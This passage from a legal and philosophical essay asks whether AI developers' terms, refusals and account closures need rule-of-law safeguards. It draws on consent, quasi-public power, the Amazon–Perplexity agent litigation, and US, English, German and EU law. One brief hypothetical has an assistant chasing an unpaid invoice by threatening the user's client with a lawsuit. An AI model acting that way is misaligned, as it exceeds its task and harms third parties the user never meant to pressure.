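The power to rewrite the terms widens the problem, because the company can change any promise it has made. Companies usually treat continued use as agreement. Anthropic's terms for customers of its Irish subsidiary apply to people who use the service even "in the absence of such agreement". That may be good law, since someone who uses a service can expect conditions, but it is odd to call it consent. SpaceXSI promises only to put a new date on its page, so a user who doesn't look can accept a change unknowingly.

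These changes come often. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 2 January 2025. By the end of October 2026, the company had replaced them at least five times and changed its name from xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company may freely transfer its side of the contract, but users may not transfer theirs. An OpenAI user who read the main terms in January would also have to follow OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November and which prevail wherever the two conflict.

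When an assistant acts for its users, it is even less clear what they have consented to. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), published on 9 September, told users of the social network that from 9 October they would be responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Continuing to use X after that date counted as agreement. SpaceXSI has a similar clause for Grok, which covers actions such as sending messages, changing files and dealing with banks. The company disclaims all liability for these actions as far as the law permits.

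Suppose the translator asks an assistant to chase an unpaid invoice, and it threatens her best client with a lawsuit. It is fair for her to bear some responsibility because she set the task, just as an employer answers for what a clerk does at work. But an employer interviews and trains the clerk, and can tell him to stop threatening people. The translator's assistant behaves as its developer trained it to, and the developer may replace the model overnight. She has accepted responsibility for conduct that she can't predict and that the developer largely shapes.

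### Holding the company to its side

If the translator's consent makes the rules legitimate, it does so only for the rules she agreed to. A company that closes her account under a secret instruction to its filter, or for conduct that its usage policy allows, is acting without that consent. Under Fuller's reasoning, she had a complaint only because the company had asked her to follow its rules. The consent argument fills part of the gap in that reasoning, because she has also given the company her promise to obey, and usually her money, in exchange.

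Of the formal principles, consent therefore gives the most support to congruence, which requires the company to apply its rules as announced. It gives users little claim to a hearing or reasons unless the company has promised them. Google has promised them, with exceptions, so a Google user can ask for a reason the company owes her. An OpenAI user can insist that the company actually determined that one of its grounds applied, and that it receive her appeal.

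A very broad clause protects the company against lawsuits, but the more discretion it gives the company, the weaker the moral argument from consent, because the user has less idea what she is accepting. A developer that wants to say its users authorised its decisions therefore has a reason to tell them in advance what those decisions will be.

Someone also has to enforce the promise. All four contracts give the user access to a judge or arbitrator outside the company. OpenAI's arbitration takes place by video where possible, before a retired judge or a California lawyer, and a user may go to a small claims court instead. For a small dispute, that could well be easier than an ordinary lawsuit. But the arbitrator can award the translator only what the contract and the law entitle her to. OpenAI's contract excludes liability for lost profits and data, the two things she lost. Unless the law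 overrides that clause, she could win her case and recover almost nothing.

### People who never clicked

Many people are subject to a developer's rules because someone else accepted them. If an employee opens an account with her work email address, OpenAI may add it to her employer's business account. The employer's administrator can then read her chats and restrict or remove her access. OpenAI tells her about the transfer unless the employer has already warned her. An employee who is required to use a particular assistant may have to look for another job if she refuses its terms, which makes Hume's ship a better comparison.

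Acceptance of the terms is an even weaker justification for applying a developer's rules to pupils. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, only a person with authority to bind the school may accept on its behalf. That is a sensible way to contract with an institution, and a school also chooses textbooks without asking each child. But a pupil whose essay the assistant refuses to discuss has not authorised anything, and the law may require her to attend the class. She might properly complain to the school first, but if the school doesn't know why the assistant refused either, only the developer can answer her.

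A developer's rules also affect people who never use the assistant. An employer might paste in forty job applications and ask which five people to interview. OpenAI forbids users of its consumer service to use the model's output about a person to make decisions on employment, credit, housing and similar matters. This rule protects applicants, but the employer made the promise to OpenAI, and an applicant would have trouble enforcing it even if he found out it had been broken. Google says its terms "don't create any legal rights for other people or organizations". The developer could close the employer's account, but that would not reverse the decision about the applicant.

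Developers also hold information about people who never gave it to them. King and colleagues note that the web pages on which companies train their models often contain personal data, collected without people's knowledge or consent. The witness in the stabbing case is in a similar position. When the translator submitted his statement, she vouched to the company that she had every permission she needed, but he has probably never heard of her or the company. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to share what users type with the police at its sole discretion. If a developer shared the witness's statement this way, it could tell the translator that she had agreed to it, but it would need a different justification for the witness.

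## Do AI assistants give their developers quasi-public power?

The witness in the stabbing case never used the assistant or accepted its terms, so the developer can't answer him by saying that he consented or could stop using it. The same can be true of job applicants, shopkeepers and newspapers when someone else uses an assistant to read applications, choose where to buy or summarise the news. On a different argument, the developer owes both these people and its users some of what a public authority would owe them, because it has quasi-public power. Quasi-public power is private power that resembles a public authority's because many people depend on it for important things and cannot easily avoid it.

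De Gregorio (2022), in *How does digital constitutionalism reframe the discourse on rights and powers?*, argues that large online platforms now make decisions that people would usually expect from public authorities, and that constitutional safeguards should extend to these "quasi-public functions". He mentions Twitter's decision to silence Donald Trump in 2021, and the pandemic, when work and schooling moved partly onto private services.

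For AI assistants, the argument has four steps.

1. Many people depend on assistants for important things.
2. The developer decides who may use its assistant and how the assistant behaves.
3. The people affected cannot easily avoid these decisions or contest them.
4. Whoever holds power of this kind ought to exercise it in line with rule-of-law values.

The first three steps are mostly factual, although "important" and "easily" leave room for judgement. The developers' contracts and specifications establish the second. The fourth is a moral claim that Krygier would accept and Hayek would reject, and no usage figure could prove it.

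Size alone doesn't establish any of the steps. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. It also notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's index tracked for 2022. Companies have clearly gained ground on governments and universities. But a company could lead the world in research and still have little power over a translator who could switch to another product within a few hours.

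### What it means to govern

Writers who make the fourth step often say that technology companies "govern" people, but they mean different things by it.

*The New Governors* (2018), by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, examines how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decided which posts to remove. Facebook's early moderators had about a page of instructions and otherwise deleted what felt wrong to them. As the site grew, the company wrote detailed rules and trained people to apply them. Klonick calls such companies governors because they had built something like a legal system, with a central body, a set of rules and procedures for applying them. An AI developer with a usage policy, automated enforcement and an appeals form governs in this sense, but so does a chess forum with three volunteer moderators. Governing in Klonick's sense therefore doesn't by itself amount to quasi-public power.

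Gowder's *The Networked Leviathan* (2023) focuses more on the task of governing than on the machinery for doing it. A platform governs when it tries to get a large and varied population to behave tolerably, for instance by stopping fraud or the sale of counterfeit masks. Gowder thinks companies do this badly for reasons that political scientists know from studying states. Staff at head office know too little about users' circumstances, and they struggle to stick to a policy when dropping it would bring short-term profit. He would give ordinary users a share in the decisions, partly because they have the knowledge that head office lacks. There is hardly any population to govern when the translator works alone with her assistant, but there is one when people use assistants to deal with, or cheat, one another.

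The philosopher Seth Lazar has the broadest conception of governing. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he defines it as settling, implementing and if necessary enforcing the norms that constitute an institution or community. He writes about what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people deal with each other, such as search engines, marketplaces and dating apps. Unlike a telephone line, these systems can monitor those dealings and adjust them as they happen. They give their makers power over users and affect how much power users have over each other. For example, a marketplace's ranking system can ruin a seller, and it can make it easy or hard for a dishonest seller to exploit buyers.

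Lazar says that ChatGPT and Claude govern their users. He thinks the real target of alignment, the work of making a model follow intended values, is the user, although developers describe it as a way of controlling the model. For example, developers want to stop users from getting bomb-making instructions. He adds that the written principles used in training overlap and conflict, so the model does much of the interpreting, and its developers cannot foresee the results in detail. He says the model also exercises power in that limited sense.

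If so, perhaps no one decided to refuse the translator on Tuesday, and the refusal only partly fits the usual picture of arbitrary power, in which a ruler does as he pleases.

### Locked doors

One reason given earlier for regarding a refusal as product design was that it removes an option without telling the user to do anything. Lazar disputes this reasoning with an imaginary city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose residents spend most of their lives inside a single set of digital systems. The software makes theft and assault impossible and blocks any message that breaks the designers' norms. Nobody there obeys or disobeys a law, but Lazar thinks it obvious that residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible.

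That seems right about Pre-Emptopolis, but the example gets much of its force from the residents having nowhere else to live. Someone whose translation program won't handle one document still has many other ways to get it translated. The thought experiment shows that removing options can be a way of ruling people, but it doesn't establish how many options someone has to control, or how important those options have to be, before removing them amounts to ruling.

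Lazar also defends the moral step directly by asking what power is used for, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it. A company that produces good results has answered only the first question. If it treats its users well but could stop whenever it liked, the users are still exposed to wrongful interference and still stand below the company in a hierarchy. Procedures that bind the company reduce both problems because users can hold the company to them.

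Lazar, though, argues that good procedure is not enough either, because authority to govern has to come from the community through democratic procedures. He thinks many decisions of Meta's Oversight Board are reasonable and procedurally impeccable, but denies that the Board has this authority, since Facebook created it unilaterally. Someone can accept his case for binding procedures without accepting this requirement, because democratic authorisation concerns who may make the rules, while legality concerns how they are made.

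He allows one large exception, which is that a person acting within a domain that is properly her own may use her power however she likes. A developer will say that its model is such a domain, just as a menu is for a café owner. To assess that claim, we need a way to tell when a private product is no longer only its owner's concern.

### A test

A ferry company might run the only boat to an island of 8,000 people, who depend on it to reach hospital and work. The company has little discretion if the law fixes its fares and timetable, but a lot if it can cancel a sailing or ban a passenger as it sees fit. If it also begins deciding which island shops' parcels to carry first, it makes rules for dealings between other people, and a baker who loses customers to a rival has reason to ask what those rules are.

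The example contains five considerations that recur in the literature: scale, the importance of the good, the lack of substitutes, discretion, and rule-making over dealings between other people. The first three have to occur together. A crossword site with fifty million players has scale but provides nothing they badly need, and the owner of a village's only piano has no local competitor but matters to very few people. Legality has something left to correct only if the company has discretion. A company that makes rules for other people's dealings with each other resembles a government more than a water utility. None of the five has an agreed threshold, and courts use their own, narrower tests.

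One objection is that newspapers, search engines and banks have long stood between people and important things. Lazar accepts that go-betweens such as brokers, critics and matchmakers are old. He sees something new in a single system that can treat each person differently, as a matchmaker does, while reaching as many people as a law. Its owner can also change it overnight, while a legislature usually has to give people time to adjust.

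The comparison with older intermediaries such as newspapers and banks doesn't clearly favour the developer. The test explains why a newspaper owes no hearing to someone whose letter it leaves out, since he can write to another paper or post the letter online. But a bank that closes a customer's only account can leave her unable to receive wages or pay rent, and most people think the bank owes her at least a warning. If assistants turn out to be more like banks than newspapers, the comparison counts against the developer.

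### Information

Assistants reach enough people to meet the condition of scale. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Users sought information in roughly a quarter of their messages, up from 14% a year earlier.

Far fewer people relied on assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey across 48 countries and territories, found that 7% of people used AI chatbots for news each week, and 15% of those under 25. These figures are probably out of date by now, but at the time chatbot use for news was growing and had not replaced television, websites or social media.

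A developer's discretion over an assistant's answers matters more if those answers can change what people think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations shifted opinions, and additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The researchers had told the models to persuade, whereas an assistant answering a question about pension rules usually has no such instruction. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a developer could do, but poor evidence of what ordinary answers do now. It still bears on developers' discretion because they control how their models are trained.

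Users have many alternatives to any one assistant. If they distrust one company's account of a tax reform, they can quickly check it with another assistant, a web search or a newspaper. Assistants may also make people less dependent on older gatekeepers. A patient who gets a consultant's letter full of Latin can ask an assistant to explain it instead of waiting three weeks for an appointment. We would exaggerate the overall growth in intermediaries' power if we counted only what assistants gain and ignored what doctors, lawyers and search engines lose.

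However, substitutes protect a reader only when she suspects a problem. The translator knew that the assistant had refused her, but someone who asks about a strike and gets a fluent answer that omits the union's main demand sees no gap. If a newspaper omitted the demand, a union official could point to the article and complain, but nobody else sees a private answer, and the next person to ask may get a different one. Readers can easily avoid an assistant and still be unable to contest what it does, so the third step of the argument is half true for them.

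Publishers are in a weaker position than readers. In browsing data from March 2025, the Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary at the top of a Google search clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The searches may have differed in other ways, since simple questions tend to produce summaries and need fewer clicks. Even so, a local paper that relies on search traffic depends on how Google decides to summarise its work, and it has no real bargaining power against Google. It cannot switch to another search engine, because its readers choose which one to use.

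AI developers have wide influence over ordinary readers but not yet quasi-public power, because alternatives are plentiful and cheap. A company that combines a dominant search engine with an assistant comes much closer to having such power over publishers. Much of that power comes from the search engine, so an independent developer with the same model would have far less.

### Work

Many people used AI assistants at work in 2025, but most did not depend on them. In the third quarter, Gallup found that 45% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and only about 10% used it daily. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up an email twice a month would hardly notice losing it.

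But wide use can make a tool indispensable, even to people who would have been content without it. Suppose the translator manages 500 words an hour by hand and 1,000 with an assistant. Before assistants existed, law firms paid 10 cents a word, so she earned $50 an hour. Once most translators have an assistant, competition brings the price down to 6 cents. She now earns $60 an hour with the assistant, a fifth more than before, but would earn half that, $30, if she lost it.

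She depends on assistants in general. If all developers excluded her, she would lose $30 an hour, and that loss measures the power they would have over her. A single company has less power, which comes only from the difficulty of switching to another assistant, unless her clients insist on its product.

Discretion is easier to establish. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* describes a proposed class action in which two subscribers to Perplexity, an AI search company, allege that it sold them fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" reduced the service partway through, without notice. No court has yet tested the allegation. If it is true, Perplexity made the kind of mid-term change that a firm with deadlines cannot plan around, though an ordinary claim for breach of contract may be a sufficient remedy.

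Job applicants have less choice than people who use assistants for their own work. Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers, told a federal court in California that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools over the period covered by a discrimination lawsuit. The figure doesn't show how many of those decisions depended on AI, but it indicates the scale at which one supplier's software can operate. An applicant doesn't choose the software, often won't know which product an employer uses, and can avoid it only by not applying.

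Mistaken rejections are more dangerous when many employers rely on the same model. Suppose a good candidate applies to five firms, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly screening her out. All five will reject her about once in 400 times if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they all use one model that misreads her career break in the same way. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing one algorithm can hurt employers too, because it can lower the overall quality of hiring even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

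The developer can reasonably reply that the power belongs to the employer, who decided to use the model, wrote the instructions, and could interview anyone it liked. Lazar's account excludes systems that only analyse information for a human decision-maker, such as the models judges consult about bail. A manager who reads all forty applications and asks an assistant for a second opinion is in much the same position as those judges. But Lazar does include systems that filter and summarise what people send one another. An assistant does this if it selects five applications for the manager and she never sees the other thirty-five.

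Even then, the applicant should take her complaint to the employer first, since only the employer knows what it was looking for. But the employer can't see that four other firms have rejected her for the same reason. The developer might find such a pattern by testing its model, and only the developer could correct it for all five firms at once. So the developer of a screening model that much of an industry uses holds a share of quasi-public power over applicants, while a developer whose general assistant a few managers use for shortlisting, perhaps against its usage policy, holds very little. A single developer has real but limited power over freelancers and firms that use its product themselves, and the leading developers together have much more.

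### Services

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can fill a shopping basket, book a train ticket or complete an application form. An agent therefore stands between its user and the service provider, who may not want it there.

The leading dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with an optional agent. When a user asks the agent to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms, and was now sending them in without telling Amazon. The agent didn't identify itself, so Amazon could not easily block it.

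Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of Amazon's store, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it heard the appeal. *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that news publishers supported Amazon because they also want to shut out agents they haven't authorised. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

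On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The main question in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the court treated the agent as a tool, so it concluded that the user gains access, with the agent's help. Judge Smith was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in. The court reasoned that an unclear criminal statute should not catch people who had no notice that it applied to them, which is Fuller's demand for clarity directed at the state.

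The ruling is narrow. It doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the party gaining access. It also leaves Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. On 10 September, the court declined to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

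Amazon then turned to contract law for two moves, as *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) explains. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the Ninth Circuit. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

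Amazon has some legitimate reasons to block Meta's Muse assistant, since a shop should be able to keep out software that endangers its customers' accounts. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists security, privacy and transparency among Amazon's concerns. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

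Amazon also has commercial reasons, since agents skip the personalised pages on which it recommends products. Perplexity, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), said that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon has its own assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me that shops from other brands inside its app. Amazon's spokesperson said that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Generality requires Amazon to apply this rule to Buy For Me as well.

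At present, this dispute shows the website's power more clearly than the developer's. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world, yet Amazon shut its agent out over a weekend. This stopped Muse from buying a pushchair for the shopper who had sent it, though she could still buy one herself. She also got a popup saying that an unauthorised agent broke conditions she had agreed to, which is more of an explanation than the translator received. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether shoppers want agents at all. Until many of them do, the first step of the argument fails for shopping.

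Perplexity's success in court may cause problems for developers later. It won by arguing that the agent has no intent apart from what the user directs, so the agent's acts on Amazon are the user's acts. But if that is right, a developer that stops the agent from visiting certain shops is restricting what the user can do, and can no longer say that it is only adjusting its own product. If the agent instead acts for the developer, then the developer is dealing with the shops and should expect to answer to them. Perplexity doesn't have to choose between these positions under the court's narrow holding, because "access" under a hacking statute is a technical question. Still, a company that wants users to bear responsibility for an agent has less claim to treat its own conduct as a private matter.

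Agents could give developers more rule-making power over other people's dealings than chatbots did. For example, if two stationers sell the same paper at the same price, an agent might always order from the one that promises delivery by noon. This makes no difference if one shopper uses the agent, but if ten million do, a small change in how it weighs delivery times could put one of the stationers out of business. That stationer has no contract with the developer, gets no notice of the change and may never learn why his orders stopped. Sellers already face this with search rankings and Amazon, and an agent that compares every shop on the web might weaken Amazon's power over them. Agents could leave sellers freer or just move that power to developers, depending on how many agents shoppers use and how differently those agents choose.

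So developers of shopping agents do not yet hold quasi-public power, although they could acquire it quickly. Developers whose assistants control access to public services would hold it more clearly. Suppose a housing office closed its counter and telephone line and accepted applications only through three approved assistants. A tenant whose developer closed her account could switch to one of the other two, if either developer accepted her. If neither did, a private company's unexplained decision would have cut her off from a benefit to which she is legally entitled. The office would be at fault for leaving her no other way to apply, but the developer would be doing part of the office's job.

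## How have courts and legislatures treated private bodies with power over the public?

Under the state action doctrine, constitutional rights in the United States restrain government but, with few exceptions, not private parties. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because the Constitution forbids a state to take property without due process of law. An American court would therefore expect a housing office to hear a tenant before stopping her benefit. If an AI developer locked her out of the only way to apply, she could end up just as poor, but she would probably have no constitutional claim against the developer.

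But constitutional rights are only one source of duties. Legislatures, and judges applying contract law or old common-law rules, have several times required private bodies that could not jail or tax anyone to give notice and reasons, or to listen to the person concerned.

### The company town

In the 1940s the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, including its houses, streets, sewers and shops. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a pavement near the post office. The company required written permission for this and told her she would not get it. When she refused to leave, a deputy sheriff paid by the company to police the town arrested her, and a state court convicted her of trespass. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Chickasaw worked like any other town, and its residents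 needed free access to ideas as much as other citizens.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more its users' rights limit his own. That principle could cover an AI company that invites the public to sign up, but the Court later rejected such a broad reading. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), it held that strikers had no First Amendment right to picket inside a privately owned shopping centre, which was open to the public but did not function as a town.

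A dispute about electricity is closer to the translator's. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility in Pennsylvania cut off Catherine Jackson's power over unpaid bills. She argued that due process entitled her to notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The Court ruled against her because supplying electricity was not a power that traditionally belonged to the state alone. It did so even though the state regulated the company heavily, and even assuming the company had a monopoly. Four years later, in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft*, the Court considered a city-owned utility that had also cut off a household's power. Because this utility was public, due process required it to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with authority to correct it before it disconnected them.

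*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) further narrowed the exception for public functions. New York law requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and the city had chosen a private non-profit to run Manhattan's. Two producers made a film criticising the non-profit, which later suspended them from its services. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor. Under this exception, the Constitution binds a private body only if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections or a company town, and the Court found that hosting other people's speech does not qualify.

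Translating documents and answering questions are not traditionally and exclusively government functions, so the Constitution gives the translator no right to a hearing before an American developer closes her account. A government contract would not change that by itself. But the Supreme Court recognises state action when government compels a private body to act, so a user whose account a developer closed on an official's orders would have a better argument.

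### When a company's rules are speech

The Constitution can also protect the company. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media platforms from suppressing posts they disliked. Parts of Florida's law resemble Fuller's list. It required platforms to publish their standards, apply them consistently, tell users about changes in advance, and change the rules no more than once every 30 days. Both states' laws also required platforms to explain removals to the affected users.

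In 2022, a federal appeals court blocked much of Florida's social media law, including its limit on how often platforms could change their rules and its requirement that they apply those rules consistently. The court found that it was probably constitutional to require platforms to publish their standards and to let expelled users retrieve their data for 60 days. Another appeals court upheld the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments and sent the cases back because neither court had considered everything the laws might cover.

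Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless gave platforms a strong argument. When Facebook or YouTube decides which posts to show in its main feed, it makes an expressive choice, much as a newspaper editor does, and a state may not override that choice to get a better balance of opinions. The platforms were protected because of the kind of activity the law interfered with, and their size and influence did not remove that protection.

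If a state ordered an assistant to discuss subjects its developer had told it to avoid, the developer would certainly cite *Moody*, but it is unclear how far that argument would succeed. Kagan noted that filtering email or managing online payments might call for a different analysis from curating a feed, and the translator's private drafts look more like email. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI system to decide what counts as hateful. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

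*Moody* leaves more room for procedural duties than for duties about content. A law that makes companies explain individual decisions fails if it burdens their expression too heavily, so it matters how many explanations the law requires. A duty to explain every refusal might well be too heavy a burden. A duty to explain account closures would apply far less often and would leave the company free to decide what its model says.

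### The innkeeper, the doctor and the racehorse trainer

English judges required innkeepers to take in travellers. In *R v Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had turned away a man who arrived late on a Sunday night, after the family had gone to bed, and who would not give his name. The court convicted the innkeeper because he had room and the guest was willing to pay. Someone who offers lodging to travellers in general may not choose which ones to accept. Common carriers, who transport goods or passengers for anyone who pays, had a similar duty.

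An innkeeper's duty to serve travellers rests partly on his open invitation to the public and partly on the fact that a traveller may find no other bed that night. The innkeeper can refuse for good cause, such as a full house or a drunken guest. He doesn't have to hold a hearing first, but he has to give his reasons later if he must defend the refusal in court. Developers also invite the general public, but a user who can switch to a rival's website is much less exposed than a traveller with nowhere else to stay. A duty to accept customers would also do little to settle which requests a developer's model must fulfil.

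California's doctrine of fair procedure requires more. Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, was on Metropolitan Life's list of preferred doctors under a contract that let either side end it "with or without cause" on 30 days' notice. In 1992 the insurer removed him. When he asked why, it first answered that it needed no reason, then said that his malpractice record did not meet its standards. Patients had sued him four times, all before he signed the contract. Three had dropped their claims and one had settled for $713,000. He asked for a hearing and did not get one. He said that other insurers and medical groups then dropped him too, and that his practice collapsed.

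In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an insurer might have to give a doctor a fair procedure before removing him from its preferred provider list. The doctor had to prove that the insurer was so powerful that removal significantly impaired an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. If he did, a contract clause allowing removal without cause would not defeat his right. Earlier cases had left the form of the procedure flexible, as long as the person got adequate notice of the charges and a reasonable opportunity to respond.

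This is the American ruling most useful to the translator, since it applied to a private company that had no state authority and relied on the kind of clause some developers still use. But she would probably fail its test today, because losing one assistant does not significantly impair an ordinary translator's ability to work when she can use three others. She would have a better case if the others refused her because the first had closed her account, which is roughly what Potvin alleged. No court seems to have extended the doctrine to someone who has lost only a tool, however important to her work.

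Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, may be another obstacle. It shields online services from many claims over how they handle content that other people provide. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court relied on it to reject a journalist's claims over her closed account. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a developer that closes an account because of what a user typed in private.

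An English court had taken a similar approach to California's in *Nagle v. Feilden* (1966). Florence Nagle trained racehorses, but the Jockey Club would not license women, so her head lad held the licence for her. She had no contract with the club, and a lower court struck out her claim before trial, but the Court of Appeal restored it. Because the club controlled flat racing on all the important courses, Lord Denning and his colleagues thought it at least arguable that the club could not refuse her a licence arbitrarily or capriciously. The club then gave her one, so no trial tested the principle.

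The deciding feature was control over an entire trade, which no developer of a general assistant has today.

*McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978) distinguished what such a body owes applicants from what it owes licence holders. A man who had repeatedly been refused a boxing manager's licence wanted to know the case against him and to have a hearing. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that the boxing board had to be honest and fair with an applicant but did not have to give him reasons. He said that taking away a licence somebody already holds is different and requires notice of the charges, a hearing and an unbiased tribunal. By this reasoning, a developer would owe less to a new customer it turned down than to the translator, who had two years of work in her account.

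### Football fans and Facebook users

German courts have gone further than American ones by letting constitutional rights influence the law between private parties, a doctrine called indirect horizontal effect. A civil court would have to consider the translator's constitutional rights when interpreting broad terms in the civil code, such as good faith or unfair disadvantage, though she couldn't sue a company directly for violating the constitution.

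In the leading case, police investigated a teenage Bayern Munich supporter after a scuffle between fans at a match in Duisburg in 2006. The home club banned him from every professional stadium in Germany for about two years, which it could do because the clubs had authorised one another to issue such bans. Prosecutors dropped the investigation, but the ban stayed in place.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) starts from freedom of contract. In principle, people may choose "when, with whom and under what circumstances" they make contracts, and they owe each other no general duty of equal treatment. The court made an exception for organisers who open an event to a large public without regard to who comes, where exclusion seriously limits a person's part in social life. Such organisers, in this case a club, need an objective reason to keep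 someone out. Equal treatment also means that the club must normally hear the person first and must give its reasons if he asks. The excluded fan still lost, because the club had a well-founded worry that he would cause trouble and did not have to prove that he had committed a crime.

His case resembles the translator's in several ways. Nobody was forced to let him watch football, he could follow it on television, and he had no trade at stake. The court still thought a mass event open to everyone was too important to ordinary life for the organisers to exclude people at will. A German judge could apply similar reasoning to AI assistants, though a fan banned from every stadium has lost more than a user banned by one of four developers.

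On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied similar reasoning to Facebook, which had deleted posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily blocked the accounts that posted them. The court let Facebook keep its basic power to make rules. The industry association Bitkom (2021) welcomed the confirmation that networks may set rules stricter than the criminal law and enforce them by removing posts and blocking accounts. But the court also weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business, and concluded that Facebook's terms lacked necessary safeguards.

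*Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021) describes the procedure the court required. Facebook had to commit to telling users about a deleted post at least afterwards, and about a planned account block in advance. It also had to commit to giving the reason, letting the user respond, and then making a new decision. Because its terms promised none of this, the clauses on deletion and blocking were void, and Facebook had to restore the posts.

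The difference in timing suits AI assistants fairly well. A developer could explain a refusal when it happens or soon after, but should warn the translator before closing her account. The comparison is limited because Facebook's users had lost a chance to speak in public, whereas the translator was drafting privately for a client. She would probably have to rely on her freedom to pursue her occupation, which the German constitution also protects.

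### What the Digital Services Act covers

Courts have to wait for somebody to sue. De Gregorio (2022) points out in *The Law of the Platforms* that platforms, as private actors, need not care about fundamental rights until regulation turns constitutional principles into binding rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, does this in part. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, four articles deal with how companies make and apply their rules.

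| Article | Who must comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Clear terms that describe restrictions and moderation tools, notice of significant changes, and objective and proportionate enforcement |
| 17 | Hosting services | Specific reasons, no later than the start of the restriction, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision |
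| 20 | Online platforms, except most small ones | A free complaint within at least six months, and a reasoned answer from a process that is not solely automated |
| 21 | Online platforms, except most small ones | Review by a certified independent body, free or nearly so, which cannot bind either side |

The German court required a company to give a user a hearing before closing her account, but none of these articles does. It is unsettled how much more national courts may demand now that the Act applies. The Act protects anyone who uses a service, including for business, so the translator in Lisbon would have these rights even though, as a freelancer, she loses some of the protection in OpenAI's European consumer terms.

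It is less clear whether the Act covers her assistant. The Act defines an intermediary service as one that transmits, temporarily stores or hosts information provided by its users. Hosting means storing that information at their request. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT hosts prompts, because people expect to return to old conversations and continue them. An account holding two years of glossaries does look much like storage. Lorente and Gardhouse also report the opposite view of Hacker and colleagues, who say that a language model is not a host because the model, not the user, writes the text. The two sides partly address different things, since Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the model's answers don't count as hosted information.

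If they are right, Article 17 entitles the translator to a statement of reasons when a developer closes her account over something she submitted. It probably doesn't entitle her to one for Tuesday's refusal, because the assistant did not remove or hide anything she had stored.

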